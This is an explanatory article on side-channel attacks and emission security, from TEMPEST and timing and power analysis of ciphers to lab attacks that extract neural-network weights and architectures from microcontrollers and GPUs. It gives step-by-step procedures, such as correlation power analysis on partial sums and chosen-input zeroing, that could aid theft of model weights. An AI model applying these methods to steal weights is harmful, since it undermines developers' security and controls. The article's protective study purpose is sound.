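# Side-channel attacks and emission security in the protection of AI model weights

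## How computers leak secrets: TEMPEST, timing attacks and power analysis

A side-channel attack recovers secret information from a computer's physical behaviour, such as how long it takes to do a calculation, how much current it draws, or what radio waves it gives off. The attacker needs no flaw in the software or the mathematics. Intelligence services used such attacks against cipher machines, cryptographers later used them to extract keys from smartcards, and more recently researchers have used them against chips that run neural networks, where the secret is the model's weights.

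Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training. Running the network mostly means multiplying inputs by these weights and adding up the results. Anyone who copies the weights and knows the architecture (the layout of the network's layers) can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explained their value to a thief largely by cost. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a model of that generation cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (word fragments). A thief also escapes the developer's restrictions and monitoring. Encrypting the stored file doesn't fully solve the problem, because an ordinary chip needs the unencrypted numbers to multiply with them.

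Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* (2020) defines a side channel, in the chapter *Side Channels*, as an accidental leak through a medium that was not designed or intended for communication. Emission security is narrower and covers the prevention of attacks that use stray electromagnetic signals, whether these radiate through the air or travel along wires. Anderson argues that engineers have known about side channels for years but have consistently underestimated some and spent unreasonable sums on others. NATO governments spent billions of dollars a year on shielding from the 1960s onward, and realised after the Cold War that usually nobody had been listening. The smartcard industry, by contrast, failed to anticipate an attack through the power supply, and its discovery held up bank cards for two or three years. Proof that a device leaks is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone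 will exploit the leak, and those protecting model weights could make either mistake.

### TEMPEST

TEMPEST is the cover name the US government gave to the problem of compromising emissions, and later to the standards for suppressing them. The problem is older than the name. In the First World War, armies in Flanders ran field telephone lines for miles alongside the enemy's trenches. To save weight, the cable had only one insulated wire, and the current returned through the ground. Kuhn (2003), in *Compromising emanations*, describes how German troops drove widely spaced spikes into the earth and amplified the small voltage between them, which carried the Allied conversations. According to Anderson, by 1915 this worked at 100 yards for speech and 300 yards for Morse code. The Allies responded with twisted pairs of wire, weaker currents and earth connections far behind the front.

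The Americans discovered this kind of leak by accident. During the Second World War, the US Army and Navy enciphered teletype messages with a Bell Telephone device, the 131-B2 mixer, which combined each message with a single-use tape of key characters. *TEMPEST*, a declassified history by the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, recounts that a Bell researcher noticed a spike on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory every time the mixer stepped. The spikes revealed the message's plain text. The Signal Corps did not believe this could matter in the field, so Bell placed engineers in a building on Varick Street in New York, about 80 feet from a working Army cipher centre. The engineers recorded signals for about an hour and, three or four hours later, had recovered about 75% of the text.

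Bell proposed shielding for radiated signals, filters for signals on the wires, and masking, which meant hiding the signal among others. But the shielding enclosed the mixer so thoroughly that it had trouble shedding heat and operators could barely reach the controls. The Signal Corps rejected the shielded mixer and told commanders to control an area 100 feet across around their communications centres. After the war the problem was forgotten until 1951, when the CIA, experimenting with the same mixer, read plain text a quarter of a mile down the signal line.

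After that the NSA examined every other cipher machine and found that they all radiated. In the mid-1950s, engineers tried to fix a teletypewriter that produced five small spikes for each character, one for each element of its code. They altered the relays to operate together and give a single spike, but analysts could still read the text quickly because the size of the spike changed with the character. Power analysis, which came four decades later, relies on much the same effect.

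Anderson writes that during the Suez crisis of 1956, the British Security Service broke into the Egyptian embassy in London and modified a telephone to use sound as a side channel, listening as a clerk entered the day's settings into the cipher machine. In 1960, British scientists tapped the French embassy's telex cable outside the building, ran the signal to a nearby hotel room, and found a faint second signal under the enciphered one. It was the plaintext, which had somehow passed through the cipher machine onto the cable. Kuhn takes this account from the memoirs of Peter Wright, a former Security Service scientist.

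In 1985 the wider public learned that computers had the same weakness, when the Dutch researcher Wim van Eck showed how to read a computer screen at a distance with a modified television set. Monitors of the time steered an electron beam whose strength followed the video signal, and this gave off radio waves that a receiver could turn back into a picture. Because a screen redraws the same image many times a second, an eavesdropper can average successive frames to cancel out random noise. By averaging 12 frames, or 160 milliseconds of signal, Kuhn later reconstructed a laptop's display through three plasterboard walls.

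Governments protect sensitive equipment with metal shielding around devices, cables, rooms and occasionally whole buildings. Inside the shielding, they also separate "red" equipment, which carries confidential data in readable form, from "black" equipment, such as a radio or modem, which has a connection to the outside. Filters and shields between them stop signals from jumping from a red wire to a black one that leaves the building, roughly the kind of leak that happened in the French embassy. The operations room of an air base can have hundreds of cables, and filtering them all can cost millions.

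Keeping opponents at a distance is cheaper than shielding. Under the NATO zone system, testers rate equipment by the distance beyond which an opponent can no longer exploit its emissions: 1 metre for Zone 0, 20 for Zone 1, 120 for Zone 2 and 1,200 for Zone 3. Ordinary commercial equipment tends to fall in Zone 2, so an organisation can keep its most sensitive machines in the middle of the site and shield only where it must. The documents that Edward Snowden leaked showed that the main American target for TEMPEST collection was the UN missions in New York, and even there only the handful of countries whose computers the US could not compromise with malware. Anderson takes this as a reason to see these attacks as a threat to high-value targets that an opponent can get close to. It also suggests that intelligence services will use an easier method when they have one.

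### Kocher's timing attack

TEMPEST attacks rely on a signal that carries the text more or less directly. The attack in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (Kocher, 1996) needed only one number per calculation, the time it took.

Public-key systems such as RSA raise a number y to a secret power x and keep the remainder after dividing by n, written yˣ mod n. The attacker knows y and n and wants x. Simple software starts with a result of 1 and works through x one binary digit, or bit, at a time. If the bit is 1, it multiplies the result by y; if the bit is 0, it skips this step. It then squares the result before moving to the next bit. For example, if x is 13, or 1101 in binary, the first two bits take the result from 1 to y, y², y³ and then y⁶. The third bit is 0, so the software only squares the result, giving y¹². The last bit is 1, so it multiplies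 by y to get y¹³.

Every 1 in the key costs an extra multiplication. On its own, that would seem to give away little more than how many 1s the key contains. But multiplication also takes slightly longer for some pairs of numbers than for others, and this is what makes the full attack possible:

1. The attacker records the total time for many runs with different known values of y.
2. Suppose the attacker already has the first few bits of the key. For each y, the attacker can repeat the calculation up to that point, and so knows which two numbers the target would multiply next if the next bit were a 1.
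3. The attacker works out how long that multiplication would take and subtracts it from the total for that run.
4. If the bit really is a 1, the subtraction removes a true part of the total, and the remaining times vary less from run to run. If it is a 0, the attacker has subtracted something unrelated, and they vary more.

The attacker keeps the guess with the smaller variance and moves on to the next bit, reusing the same measurements. After a wrong guess, all later predictions are effectively random and no further guess reduces the variance, so the attacker notices the mistake and backs up.

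Kocher tested this on a 120 MHz Pentium, where one multiplication took about 1,168 microseconds, with a standard deviation of only 12 microseconds. With 250 timings, the variance test correctly distinguished the right guess from a wrong one in 88.5% of trials. The attack took only about four times as much computation as the victim's own work. By 2003, David Brumley and Dan Boneh had remotely extracted a web server's private key by timing about a million decryptions.

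The obvious defence is to make every operation take the same time, but this is hard to do because compilers, memory caches and processor instructions all introduce variation. Performing the optional multiplication every time and discarding the unwanted results is not enough, because the timing of later steps still depends on the key. Random delays help less than one might expect, since the number of measurements an attacker needs grows only with the square of the timing noise. In Kocher's example, an attack that needs 1,000 measurements against a system with 10 milliseconds of variation needs about 10 million once the designer adds a random delay with a standard deviation of one second. Ten million is a lot of measurements, but cryptographers usually want a much larger margin, and the delay makes users wait several seconds for each operation.

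Kocher's preferred answer was blinding. Before the calculation, the system multiplies y by a secret random number v. Afterwards it multiplies the result by a correction factor, the inverse of vˣ, which cancels the effect of v:

(y · v)ˣ · (vˣ)⁻¹ = yˣ (mod n)

Blinding doesn't change the answer, but it hides which number went into the calculation, so the attacker can't make predictions from it. The web server that Brumley and Boneh attacked used a cryptographic library that already offered blinding, but the server software didn't use it.

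### Reading and averaging power traces

John Kelsey, Bruce Schneier, David Wagner and Chris Hall introduced the general notion of "side-channel cryptanalysis" in *Side Channel Cryptanalysis of Product Ciphers* (2000), first presented in 1998, with attacks based on timing, processor flags and the number of 1 bits in the data. Electrical power turned out to be the most productive channel. A power measurement can give thousands of numbers per run, compared with one for a timing measurement.

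Kocher, Jaffe and Jun (1999), in *Differential Power Analysis*, measured how much current a chip drew by placing a small resistor in its power or ground line and recording the voltage across it. The recording from one operation is called a trace. A one-millisecond operation sampled five million times a second gives a trace of 5,000 points. A suitable sampling device cost less than $400 at the time.

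Simple power analysis means reading a power trace directly. When a smartcard ran DES, then the standard cipher, the trace showed the cipher's 16 rounds, and at higher resolution, jumps that the processor took looked different from jumps that it skipped. If squarings and multiplications look different in the exponentiation that Kocher attacked in 1996, an attacker can read the key from a single trace. Programmers can remove most of the problem by writing code whose execution path never depends on the secret.

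Differential power analysis exploits a smaller effect, the dependence of a chip's power use on the data it handles. DES has eight lookup tables, and six bits of key enter each of them in every round. The attacker records the power traces and ciphertexts of many encryptions, guesses the six bits at one table, and uses each ciphertext to calculate a single bit that the chip must have handled if the guess is right. The attacker then sorts the traces into two groups by the value of that bit, averages each group, and subtracts one average from the other. A wrong guess sorts the traces more or less at random, so the difference approaches zero as the number of traces grows. The right guess leaves a spike at the moment when the chip handled the bit. In one measurement, the effect of a single bit was about 40 microamperes, several times smaller than the ordinary variation at that point, but averaging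 over 10,000 traces made it clearly visible. Each table has only 64 possible guesses, and the eight tables together give 48 of the cipher's 56 key bits. The attacker can find the other eight by trying every combination.

Kocher (1998) had announced the technique on a mailing list the year before, saying that every smartcard tested was vulnerable. By the time the paper appeared, the team had extracted keys from almost 50 different products. Although the paper was about cryptography, two of its remarks also matter for neural networks. The first is that multiplier circuits tend to leak a great deal about the numbers they multiply. The second is that the team had used power measurements to work out unknown algorithms by testing guesses about what a device was computing, which suggests that an attacker need not always know the design in advance.

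### Correlation power analysis

Differential analysis predicts one bit and treats the rest of the data as noise. In practice, this can produce "ghost peaks", spikes that appear for wrong guesses and are sometimes taller than the true one, as described in *Correlation Power Analysis with a Leakage Model* (2004). Two keys can also lead to nearly the same predictions. For one output bit of the fifth DES table, Brier, Clavier and Olivier found a pair of keys whose predictions agree on 56 of 64 inputs.

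They proposed to predict the power use of the whole data word, which requires a leakage model, a rule that predicts the size of the signal from the data. Most of the data-dependent current flows when a wire or a logic gate switches between 0 and 1. The natural measure is therefore the Hamming distance, the number of bits that change when one value replaces another. If the earlier value is all zeros, this equals the Hamming weight of the new value, the number of 1 bits in it. The model is a straight line:

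W = a · H(D ⊕ R) + b

W is the measured power, D the new value and R the old one. D ⊕ R (exclusive or, XOR) marks the bits that differ, and H counts them. The constant a sets the scale, and b is the power from everything else the chip is doing, plus noise.

AES, the cipher that succeeded DES, illustrates the attack. Its most common form uses a 128-bit (16-byte) key. The chip first XORs each byte of the input with one byte of the key, then looks up the result in a fixed table called the S-box.

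1. The attacker picks an intermediate value that depends on a known input and a small piece of the secret. Here it is the S-box output for one byte.
2. The attacker lists every candidate for that piece. A byte has 256.
3. For each candidate and each recorded run, the attacker calculates what the S-box output would have been and takes its Hamming weight as the predicted power.
4. The attacker computes the correlation between each candidate's predictions and the measured power, at every point in time along the traces. The candidate with the highest peak is the key byte.

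The S-box helps the attacker because it makes similar key candidates easier to tell apart. If the input byte is 0, the output for candidate 82 has no 1 bits, while the output for candidate 83, which differs from 82 in a single bit, has six. Brier and colleagues show that when the chip only XORs the data with the secret byte, without such a table, a candidate with one wrong bit in eight still reaches three quarters of the correct candidate's correlation.

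The traces let an attacker check one byte of the key without knowing the other fifteen, so repeating the procedure for all 16 bytes means testing 16 × 256 = 4,096 candidates. *Week 4*, a set of university course notes on power analysis, calls this divide and conquer. The strength of a cipher depends on an attacker having to guess the entire key at once, which would mean testing up to 2¹²⁸ candidates, about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

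Because the search takes so little computation, the main difficulty is collecting traces. The number needed grows roughly as one over the square of the correlation, so an attack whose correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.05 needs about a hundred times as many. On unprotected chips the Brier team often saw correlations between 0.6 and more than 0.9, at which a few hundred traces are ample. Noise lowers the correlation, as does other data the chip handles at the same moment. If the attacker can predict only l of the m bits in a word, the correlation is multiplied by the square root of l/m. Predicting 4 bits on a 32-bit processor should therefore take about eight times as many traces as predicting all 32, and the measured drop in correlation was close to the theoretical one, though slightly larger. By the same reasoning, an attacker would need far more traces against a chip that performs thousands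 of multiplications at once.

### General defences

Constant-time code has no branches or memory lookups that depend on the secret, so it takes the same steps whatever the secret is. This prevents timing attacks and most simple power analysis. Differential and correlation attacks still work, because the chip's power use varies with the data it handles even when the steps are the same. Constant-time code is also not easy to get right. Anderson notes that in 2019 researchers extracted signing keys by timing a security chip that had passed formal certification.

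Masking splits each sensitive value v at random into two parts, such as a fresh random number r and v ⊕ r, and the device computes on them separately. Each part looks random on its own, so its power use has no correlation with v. An attacker can still mount a higher-order attack, which combines measurements from the moments when the chip handles each part. Brier and colleagues thought such attacks were easy to frustrate by disturbing the timing as well.

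Shuffling, which performs independent operations in a random order, makes the attacker's prediction line up with the wrong moment in most of the traces. Random delays and dummy steps do the same. Signal processing can sometimes realign the traces. Added noise has the same weakness that Kocher found with random delays, because an attacker can overcome it by collecting more traces. Halving the correlation only quadruples the number needed. Kocher and colleagues warned that reducing the signal has a similar limit, since the signal rarely reaches zero and an attacker can keep averaging, though heavy shielding can make an attack impractical if the added expense and bulk are acceptable. Brier's team judged that none of these measures is secure alone, but that two or more together are "practically dissuasive".

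The remaining option is to change the secret before anyone can collect enough traces of it. Newer bank cards derive a fresh key for each transaction, so an outsider never sees two outputs from the same key. This is much harder for a neural network, which needs the same weights for every query until its developer replaces the model. Until then, an attacker with continued access can keep collecting traces and averaging out the noise.

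## Laboratory attacks that recover weights with a probe on the chip

Correlation power analysis requires a known input, a fixed secret, and a moment when the chip combines the two. Neural networks meet all three conditions. Someone who can run the network knows what goes in, and the weights are the same on every run. The chip combines them when it computes each artificial neuron, which multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products, and passes the total through a simple function.

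A chip usually can't add up hundreds of products in one step. It keeps a running total, or partial sum, in a register, which is a small storage slot inside the processor:

z(i+1) = z(i) + w(i) · x(i)

Here z(i) is the total so far, x(i) is the next input, and w(i) is the secret weight that multiplies it. An attacker who knows z(i) and x(i) only has to guess w(i). The attacker tests the candidates as in the attack on a cipher key, predicting the signal from the new total's Hamming weight or its Hamming distance from the old total. The winning candidate also gives the attacker z(i+1), which is needed to find the next weight. If weights are 8 bits long, each step has 256 candidates, as many as a byte of an AES key. An attacker who targeted the neuron's final total instead would have to guess all of its weights together.

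### A worked example

Suppose a chip multiplies a secret weight by the inputs 1, 3, 5 and 7 in four runs, each starting from a total of 0. The attacker wants to know whether the weight is 3 or 5.

| Input | Total if the weight is 3 | 1 bits | Total if the weight is 5 | 1 bits | Measured signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (binary 11) | 2 | 5 (binary 101) | 2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 9 (binary 1001) | 2 | 15 (binary 1111) | 4 | 1.9 |
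| 5 | 15 (binary 1111) | 4 | 25 (binary 11001) | 3 | 4.2 |
| 7 | 21 (binary 10101) | 3 | 35 (binary 100011) | 3 | 3.0 |

The measured signal correlates at about 0.996 with the predictions for 3 and about −0.08 with those for 5, so the attacker picks 3. A real attack tests every candidate this way but needs far more than four measurements, because real signals are much noisier.

A weight of 6 would also pass this test. Multiplying by 6 instead of 3 doubles the total, which in binary only adds a zero at the end, so the number of 1 bits stays the same. The ambiguity goes away once the register holds something other than 0. If it held 1 beforehand and the signal followed the Hamming distance, the predicted values would be 2, 3, 2 and 4 for a weight of 3, and 2, 2, 4 and 3 for a weight of 6.

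The first product can also be hard to target for other reasons. In *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026) tried to read it from the power use of a programmable chip and failed, because the chip was loading the next input at the same moment and that loading dominated the signal. They succeeded one step later by guessing the first two weights together, which meant testing 65,536 combinations.

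### Copying a whole network from a microcontroller

Batina, Bhasin and colleagues introduced this kind of attack on neural networks in *CSI NN* (2019). They attacked two microcontrollers, an 8-bit ATmega328P and a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3 running at 84 MHz. Microcontrollers are small processors of the sort found in fitness trackers and smart-home devices. They opened the package mechanically and recorded the chip's electromagnetic emissions with a near-field probe, held almost touching the chip. Their attacker could feed in known inputs but knew nothing about the architecture and had to work it out first.

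A microcontroller processes neurons one at a time. For each neuron, it does a series of multiplications and then calculates the activation function, a simple function applied to the neuron's total. These two steps look different in a trace, so the team could count neurons by eye. A network with six neurons in its hidden layer (a layer between input and output) produced six repeating patterns. In a larger network, zooming in on the part of the trace for one neuron showed 20 multiplications, one for each neuron that fed into it.

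The boundaries between layers were harder to see, so the team used correlation to find them. They attacked each neuron's weights twice, first assuming that the neuron was in the same layer as the ones before it and received the same inputs, then assuming that it was in the next layer and received those neurons' outputs. The wrong assumption gives wrong predictions and therefore a lower correlation.

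The running time of the activation function revealed which one the network used. On the 8-bit chip, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, took about 6 microseconds on average. Tanh, sigmoid and softmax require exponentials and took much longer, averaging 185, 189 and 814 microseconds respectively. The averages for tanh and sigmoid are too close to tell the two apart, but their shortest times were 52 and 152 microseconds, and their times varied with the input in different ways.

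The weights were 32-bit floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation with a sign, an exponent and a fraction, so each weight had about four billion candidates. Batina and colleagues cut this down by searching only between −5 and 5 in steps of 0.01, or by guessing only the leading bits of the fraction. Approximate values were enough because a neural network still works with a slightly wrong weight, unlike a cryptographic key, which is useless if one bit is wrong. In one case the attack returned 0.890625 for a weight of 0.89.

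Once the attacker has the first layer's weights and activation function, they can calculate its outputs, which are the second layer's inputs. The attacker can use the same traces for every layer, and the work grows in proportion to the size of the network.

The largest network they copied recognised handwritten digits and had four hidden layers of 200 neurons and roughly 280,000 weights. The original was 98.16% accurate and the copy 98.15%, with a mean weight error of 0.0025. They also copied a small network that classified colour photographs, and its accuracy fell from 78.47% to 78.11%. This took around 50,000 traces, compared with about 1,000 for a single weight in the first tests on the 8-bit chip.

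The theft is still about as complete as possible, but the chips did their multiplications one at a time and had no side-channel protection.

### The problem of parallel hardware

Batina and colleagues expected their method to work on graphics processors and other faster chips. These chips do many multiplications at once, and Brosch's team tested how that affects the attack. They built a row of multiply-and-add units on their programmable chip, gave each unit the same input and a different weight, and measured the whole chip's power use. With eight or more units running, they could not recover a single correct weight from 100,000 traces, even though they had slowed the chip to 1 MHz to make measurement easier.

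More traces might not have helped much. In simulations with no measurement noise, the attack still failed at around 15 units. The units share an input, so their activity is related, and some wrong guesses match the total power better than the right one. Averaging more traces removes random noise but can't remove these false matches. Brosch and colleagues concluded that an attacker would need a probe small enough to pick up only a few units at a time.

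### BarraCUDA: weights from a graphics processor

Graphics processing units (GPUs) run most large neural networks. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2025) was the first work to extract weights from a GPU through a physical side channel. It targeted two small Nvidia boards, the Jetson Nano and the newer Jetson Orin Nano. These are "edge" devices, which run a model inside a product such as a camera or drone instead of in a data centre. The boards ran EfficientNet-B0, a real image-recognition architecture, but with random weights.

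The attacker in this scenario already knows the architecture and uses a second, identical board to learn two things. The first is the order in which the GPU adds up its products, which the attacker needs because a wrong order makes every predicted partial sum wrong. Nvidia's software for running networks is closed, so the team disassembled the compiled programs to find the order. The second is when each weight leaks. To find out, the team ran the network many times with a weight held fixed and many times with random values in its place, then looked for moments where the two sets of traces differed.

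To reach the chip, the researchers removed the heat sink and cooled the board with a fan. The best spots for the probe included gaps between capacitors next to the chip. A probe there does not isolate a handful of units, so the limit of a few parallel units that Brosch's team found doesn't apply to every design. The attack required a very large number of traces, which the researchers had to align because a GPU doesn't schedule its work at exactly the same moment on every run.

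| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Weight format | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Time to collect traces | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to align them | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Most traces needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Computing time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Layers attacked | First two | First only |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |

The recovered parameters include weights and, on the Jetson Nano, biases, which are constants that a neuron adds to its total. EfficientNet-B0 has millions of parameters, so even the larger recovered set is less than 1% of the model.

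Horvath and colleagues stopped at the first layer on the Orin Nano because of how the chip handles 8-bit numbers. A single instruction multiplies four inputs by four weights and adds all four products to the running total. In the first layer, the input had only one channel and the other slots were empty, so the attacker could guess one weight at a time. In later layers all four slots are full, so the attacker can't isolate the effect of one weight and must guess four at once, with about four billion candidates.

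An attacker who can choose the inputs can get around this by setting three of the four to zero. The team demonstrated this on a separate single-layer network with 784 inputs and 512 neurons, where about 300,000 traces were enough on average. To attack a deeper layer, the attacker would have to find inputs to the whole network that produce zeros in the right places at that layer's input. ReLU helps because it turns every negative number into zero, but the team left open whether this would work in practice.

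The 16-bit attack on the Jetson Nano has no such obstacle. It recovers one weight at a time from known inputs, and attacking more layers should not require more traces. Each weight takes six minutes of computing, so a million would take more than 11 years on one machine, although the work is easy to divide among many. The team considered recovering the full model beyond its own resources but within reach of a well-funded company or state. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that users follow its guidelines for preventing physical access.

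### Kraken: Tensor Cores

The programs in *BarraCUDA* ran on a GPU's general-purpose cores. Large modern models mostly use Tensor Cores, units that multiply blocks of numbers with one instruction. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) attacked the Tensor Cores on a Jetson Orin Nano running at 920 MHz. Except for some antenna measurements on a larger card, they used a probe directly over the chip and positioned it with the help of an infrared image of the silicon.

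The target was a two-layer convolutional network with 8-bit weights. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across an image. The first layer had 32 kernels of nine weights each, or 288 weights in total.

A GPU divides its work into threads, which are parallel strands of the same program, and runs them in groups of 32 called warps. All 32 threads in a warp cooperate on one Tensor Core instruction. Together they write 128 results to their registers, and any given weight contributes to 16 of these, each time with a different input. The earlier attack modelled a single thread and treated everything else as noise. *Kraken* adds up the predicted bit changes for all 16 results:

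P = HD(old₁, new₁) + HD(old₂, new₂) + … + HD(old₁₆, new₁₆)

HD is the Hamming distance between the old and new contents of one register. The gain arises because the attacker now predicts more of the chip's activity, an effect that Brier and colleagues measured on 32-bit processors. Parallel work therefore helps the attacker to the extent that it uses the same weight.

Neural networks also reuse weights over time. As a kernel slides across the image, it multiplies each patch by the same nine weights, so a single trace contains many moments that depend on the same weight. Horvath and colleagues combined two or three of these moments by adding the measurements and squaring the sum, then correlated the result with the sum of the predictions. This is a higher-order attack like those used against masking, but its only purpose here was to reduce the number of traces needed.

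The team recovered all 288 weights, but the paper is inconsistent about how many traces this took. *Kraken* gives the average for the warp model as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next, and contrasts this with the "millions" that *BarraCUDA* required. Millions was the upper end of the earlier results, and the *BarraCUDA* average for 8-bit weights on the same type of board was also 300,000. If the higher figure for *Kraken* is right, the average did not fall, although the new attack faced a faster clock and a more parallel target. Combining three moments needed only about 10,000 traces to rank the correct value first, but that figure is for one weight shown in the paper, the eighth in the first kernel, and is not an average.

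This attack also relied on chosen inputs. Each stored result depended on four weights, so the team set three of the four inputs to zero and recovered one weight at a time. Otherwise they would have had to guess all four weights, 32 bits in total, at once, and would probably have needed more traces.

The trick doesn't work on large language models because users supply text, which the model converts into fixed lists of numbers called embeddings, so an attacker can't choose where the zeros go. Horvath and colleagues conclude that an attacker would have to target the individual multiplications inside the Tensor Cores. They did not attempt this, and they note that it is unclear exactly how the cores calculate their internal partial sums.

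### Exact floating-point weights

Batina's team settled for approximate weights, but in *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered every bit of one 32-bit weight on an ARM Cortex-M4 microcontroller. They used a template attack, in which the attacker first studies a device with known secrets. From 50,000 traces with known random weights, they learned what the power signal looks like for each possible Hamming weight of the product. They then attacked a weight of 1.43 and recovered it exactly in 99% of trials with 171 traces, and in every trial with 263 or more.

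To avoid testing billions of candidates, the researchers began with 40,001 values spaced 0.0001 apart, kept the six best, and searched more finely around those. The wrong candidates that took longest to rule out were the true weight divided by 2, 4, 16 or 256. In floating point, these have the same fraction as the true weight and differ only in the exponent, so the confusion is similar to that between 3 and 6 in the worked example.

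Fillo and colleagues needed few traces, but they recovered only the first weight of the first layer, which is the easiest to isolate because the attacker directly controls its input. They also built their templates on the same board they attacked. A thief would have to build templates on a different board, and the researchers did not test whether these would carry over.

### What the attacks assume

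All of these attacks need the device on a bench, often with its chip package open or its heat sink removed. That is a realistic threat for a camera or drone that anyone can buy, but much less so for a server in a guarded building. The GPUs tested were also small. Horvath and colleagues in *BarraCUDA* expected that an attacker could extend the method to data-centre GPUs by scanning each processing block, with several probes if the network kept all the blocks busy, but they did not try it.

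The use of random weights in *BarraCUDA* is probably a smaller weakness than it sounds, because Brosch and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their measurements with weights from a trained layer. But a network with random weights has no useful accuracy to compare, so the experiment can't show whether the recovered weights would make a working model. Of the attacks described here, only the one on microcontrollers was shown to recover a working model.

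The depth of the network is a more serious limit. To attack a later layer, the thief must calculate its inputs from the weights already recovered, and any errors carry forward. Batina's team recovered four hidden layers this way on a chip that did one multiplication at a time. On GPUs, *BarraCUDA* reached the second layer and *Kraken* attacked only the first.

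## Do the attacks work from a distance, or on a whole model?

An attacker needs a lot of physical access to hold a probe over a bare chip for days. Listening with an antenna from the next room, or running a program on the same server, would be much easier. Researchers have tried both, and so far they have learned a good deal about model architectures but very little about weights.

### Reading the architecture through a wall

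In *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (2026), Xiao, Feng and colleagues built ModelSpy, a radio receiver and antenna that fit in a 20-litre backpack. The receiver records a graphics card's emissions while the card runs a neural network, and a computer works out the network's layers from the recording.

The clocks and voltage regulators on a graphics card constantly give off radio waves. The strength of these waves changes when the GPU reads or writes its memory, much as an AM radio station varies the strength of its carrier wave to transmit sound. Different layers use memory differently, so their strength steps up or down as the network moves from one layer to the next.

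A second neural network turns these steps into a list of layers. Training it takes many labelled examples, and labelled radio recordings are slow to collect. But memory traffic follows roughly the same pattern as the radio signal, and attackers can log it automatically on their own computer. The team therefore trained ModelSpy on memory logs from 2,300 architectures and then adjusted it with radio recordings of another 260.

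The tests of ModelSpy covered 260 further architectures and five consumer cards, the Nvidia RTX 3060, 3060 Ti, 3070, 4060 and 4060 Ti. The average recording lasted 0.12 seconds. From one metre away, ModelSpy identified the type of layer correctly for 97.6% of the recorded time and got 94.0% of the layers' settings, such as convolutional kernel size, right. With the 3060 Ti, it identified layer types with about 96% accuracy through wood, glass or concrete. Accuracy fell to 86.7% at five metres and 42.3% at seven.

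The headline figure of 97.6% slightly overstates ModelSpy's accuracy because it is weighted by time, so long layers count for more than short ones. Xiao and colleagues also compared the recovered lists of layers with the true ones. The number of corrections needed averaged 14% of the list's length, and 20% for ResNet-101, a deep image-recognition network. ModelSpy works best if the attacker has trained it on the same model of card as the target's. Across card generations, its accuracy for layer types averaged 70.5%. Large language models often run on several GPUs at once, which would mix the GPUs' signals, and the team left that case for future work.

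ModelSpy recovers a model's architecture but not its weights. An attacker needs the architecture before trying to extract weights, and can also use it to build a stand-in for the victim's model. Xiao's team trained such stand-ins and used them to design slightly altered images intended to make the original model misclassify them. These images fooled it about 20 percentage points more often than images designed with a mixture of standard architectures.

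### Weights from a metre away

In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues also tried to read weights with an antenna. They targeted an RTX 4090, a powerful gaming card, running Llama 3.2 1B, a small open language model with about a billion weights. They tuned the receiver to the card's clock frequency of 2,565 MHz and placed the antenna 100 cm from the chip, behind glass.

Some things were easy to see in the recordings, such as how many tokens the model had generated, but individual weights were much harder to recover. Each result a Tensor Core stored depended on eight weights, and the team assumed the attacker already knew seven of them. They also limited the search to the range of values found in the model's first layer, which left 5,106 candidates for the eighth weight. They then made 2 million recordings, 500 for each of 4,000 inputs, and averaged each group of 500 to reduce noise.

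The team reported results for one weight in each of three matrices. The correct value ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. Random guessing would rank it around 2,550th on average, so the signal carries information about the weights. But an attacker who didn't already know the correct value couldn't tell that it was the fifth or twelfth candidate.

The need to know seven of the weights already is a bigger problem. Without them, the attacker would have to guess eight 16-bit numbers at once, or 128 bits. Horvath and colleagues describe a way to cut this to at most 44 bits by holding the other seven inputs constant, so that their combined contribution is a single unknown number. That still leaves up to 18 trillion combinations for every weight, and an attacker who can only send text cannot hold these inputs constant or set them to zero. The team concluded that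 exploiting the leak from a distance is not yet practical. Moving closer does help. At 25 cm without the glass, 1 million recordings gave better results than 2 million at 100 cm.

### A timing leak in Intel processors

*THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack, without an antenna, on AMX, a unit for multiplying matrices in Intel's recent server processors. AMX runs faster when more of the numbers are zero. A program with 1,000 multiplications took about 54,000 clock cycles when none of the numbers were zero and 38,700 when all were.

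The attacker in this case is an ordinary user with a program on the same server as the victim's network:

1. The attacker sends the network an input with zeros in random positions and times the response.
2. The attacker sends the reverse pattern, with the zeros and non-zeros swapped, and times that too.
3. If one pattern is clearly slower, it probably matched more non-zero inputs with non-zero weights. The attacker adds it to a tally for each position.
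4. After many pairs, positions with a non-zero weight have appeared as non-zero more often in the slower patterns. Positions with a zero weight show no such difference.

The attack took 50 minutes to correctly identify which of 64 weights were zero. Intel confirmed the finding. According to Dizani and colleagues, the attack also works against software inside SGX, Intel's system for isolating a program from the rest of the machine, because isolation doesn't change how long the multiplications take.

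However, the network attacked had a single layer, and the attack reveals only whether each weight is zero. At the same rate, finding the zeros among a billion weights would take almost 1,500 years, and the attacker still wouldn't know the values of the other weights.

### Why architecture leaks more easily

ModelSpy needed a tenth of a second of radio signal to identify a model's layers, while *Kraken* needed 2 million recordings to narrow down a few weights. Layers are easier to detect mainly because each one affects the whole chip and its memory for thousands of clock cycles or more, whereas a single weight briefly changes a few bits in some registers while the chip does many other multiplications. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of these attacks, describes how convolutional layers show up in a trace as repeating patterns, ReLU as sharp spikes and softmax as smooth curves.

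An attacker who wants the architecture can therefore discard most of the detail. Xiao's team reduced their recordings to one sample every 0.1 milliseconds. A GPU running at 2 GHz completes 200,000 clock cycles in that time, so averaging would erase any sign of a single weight.

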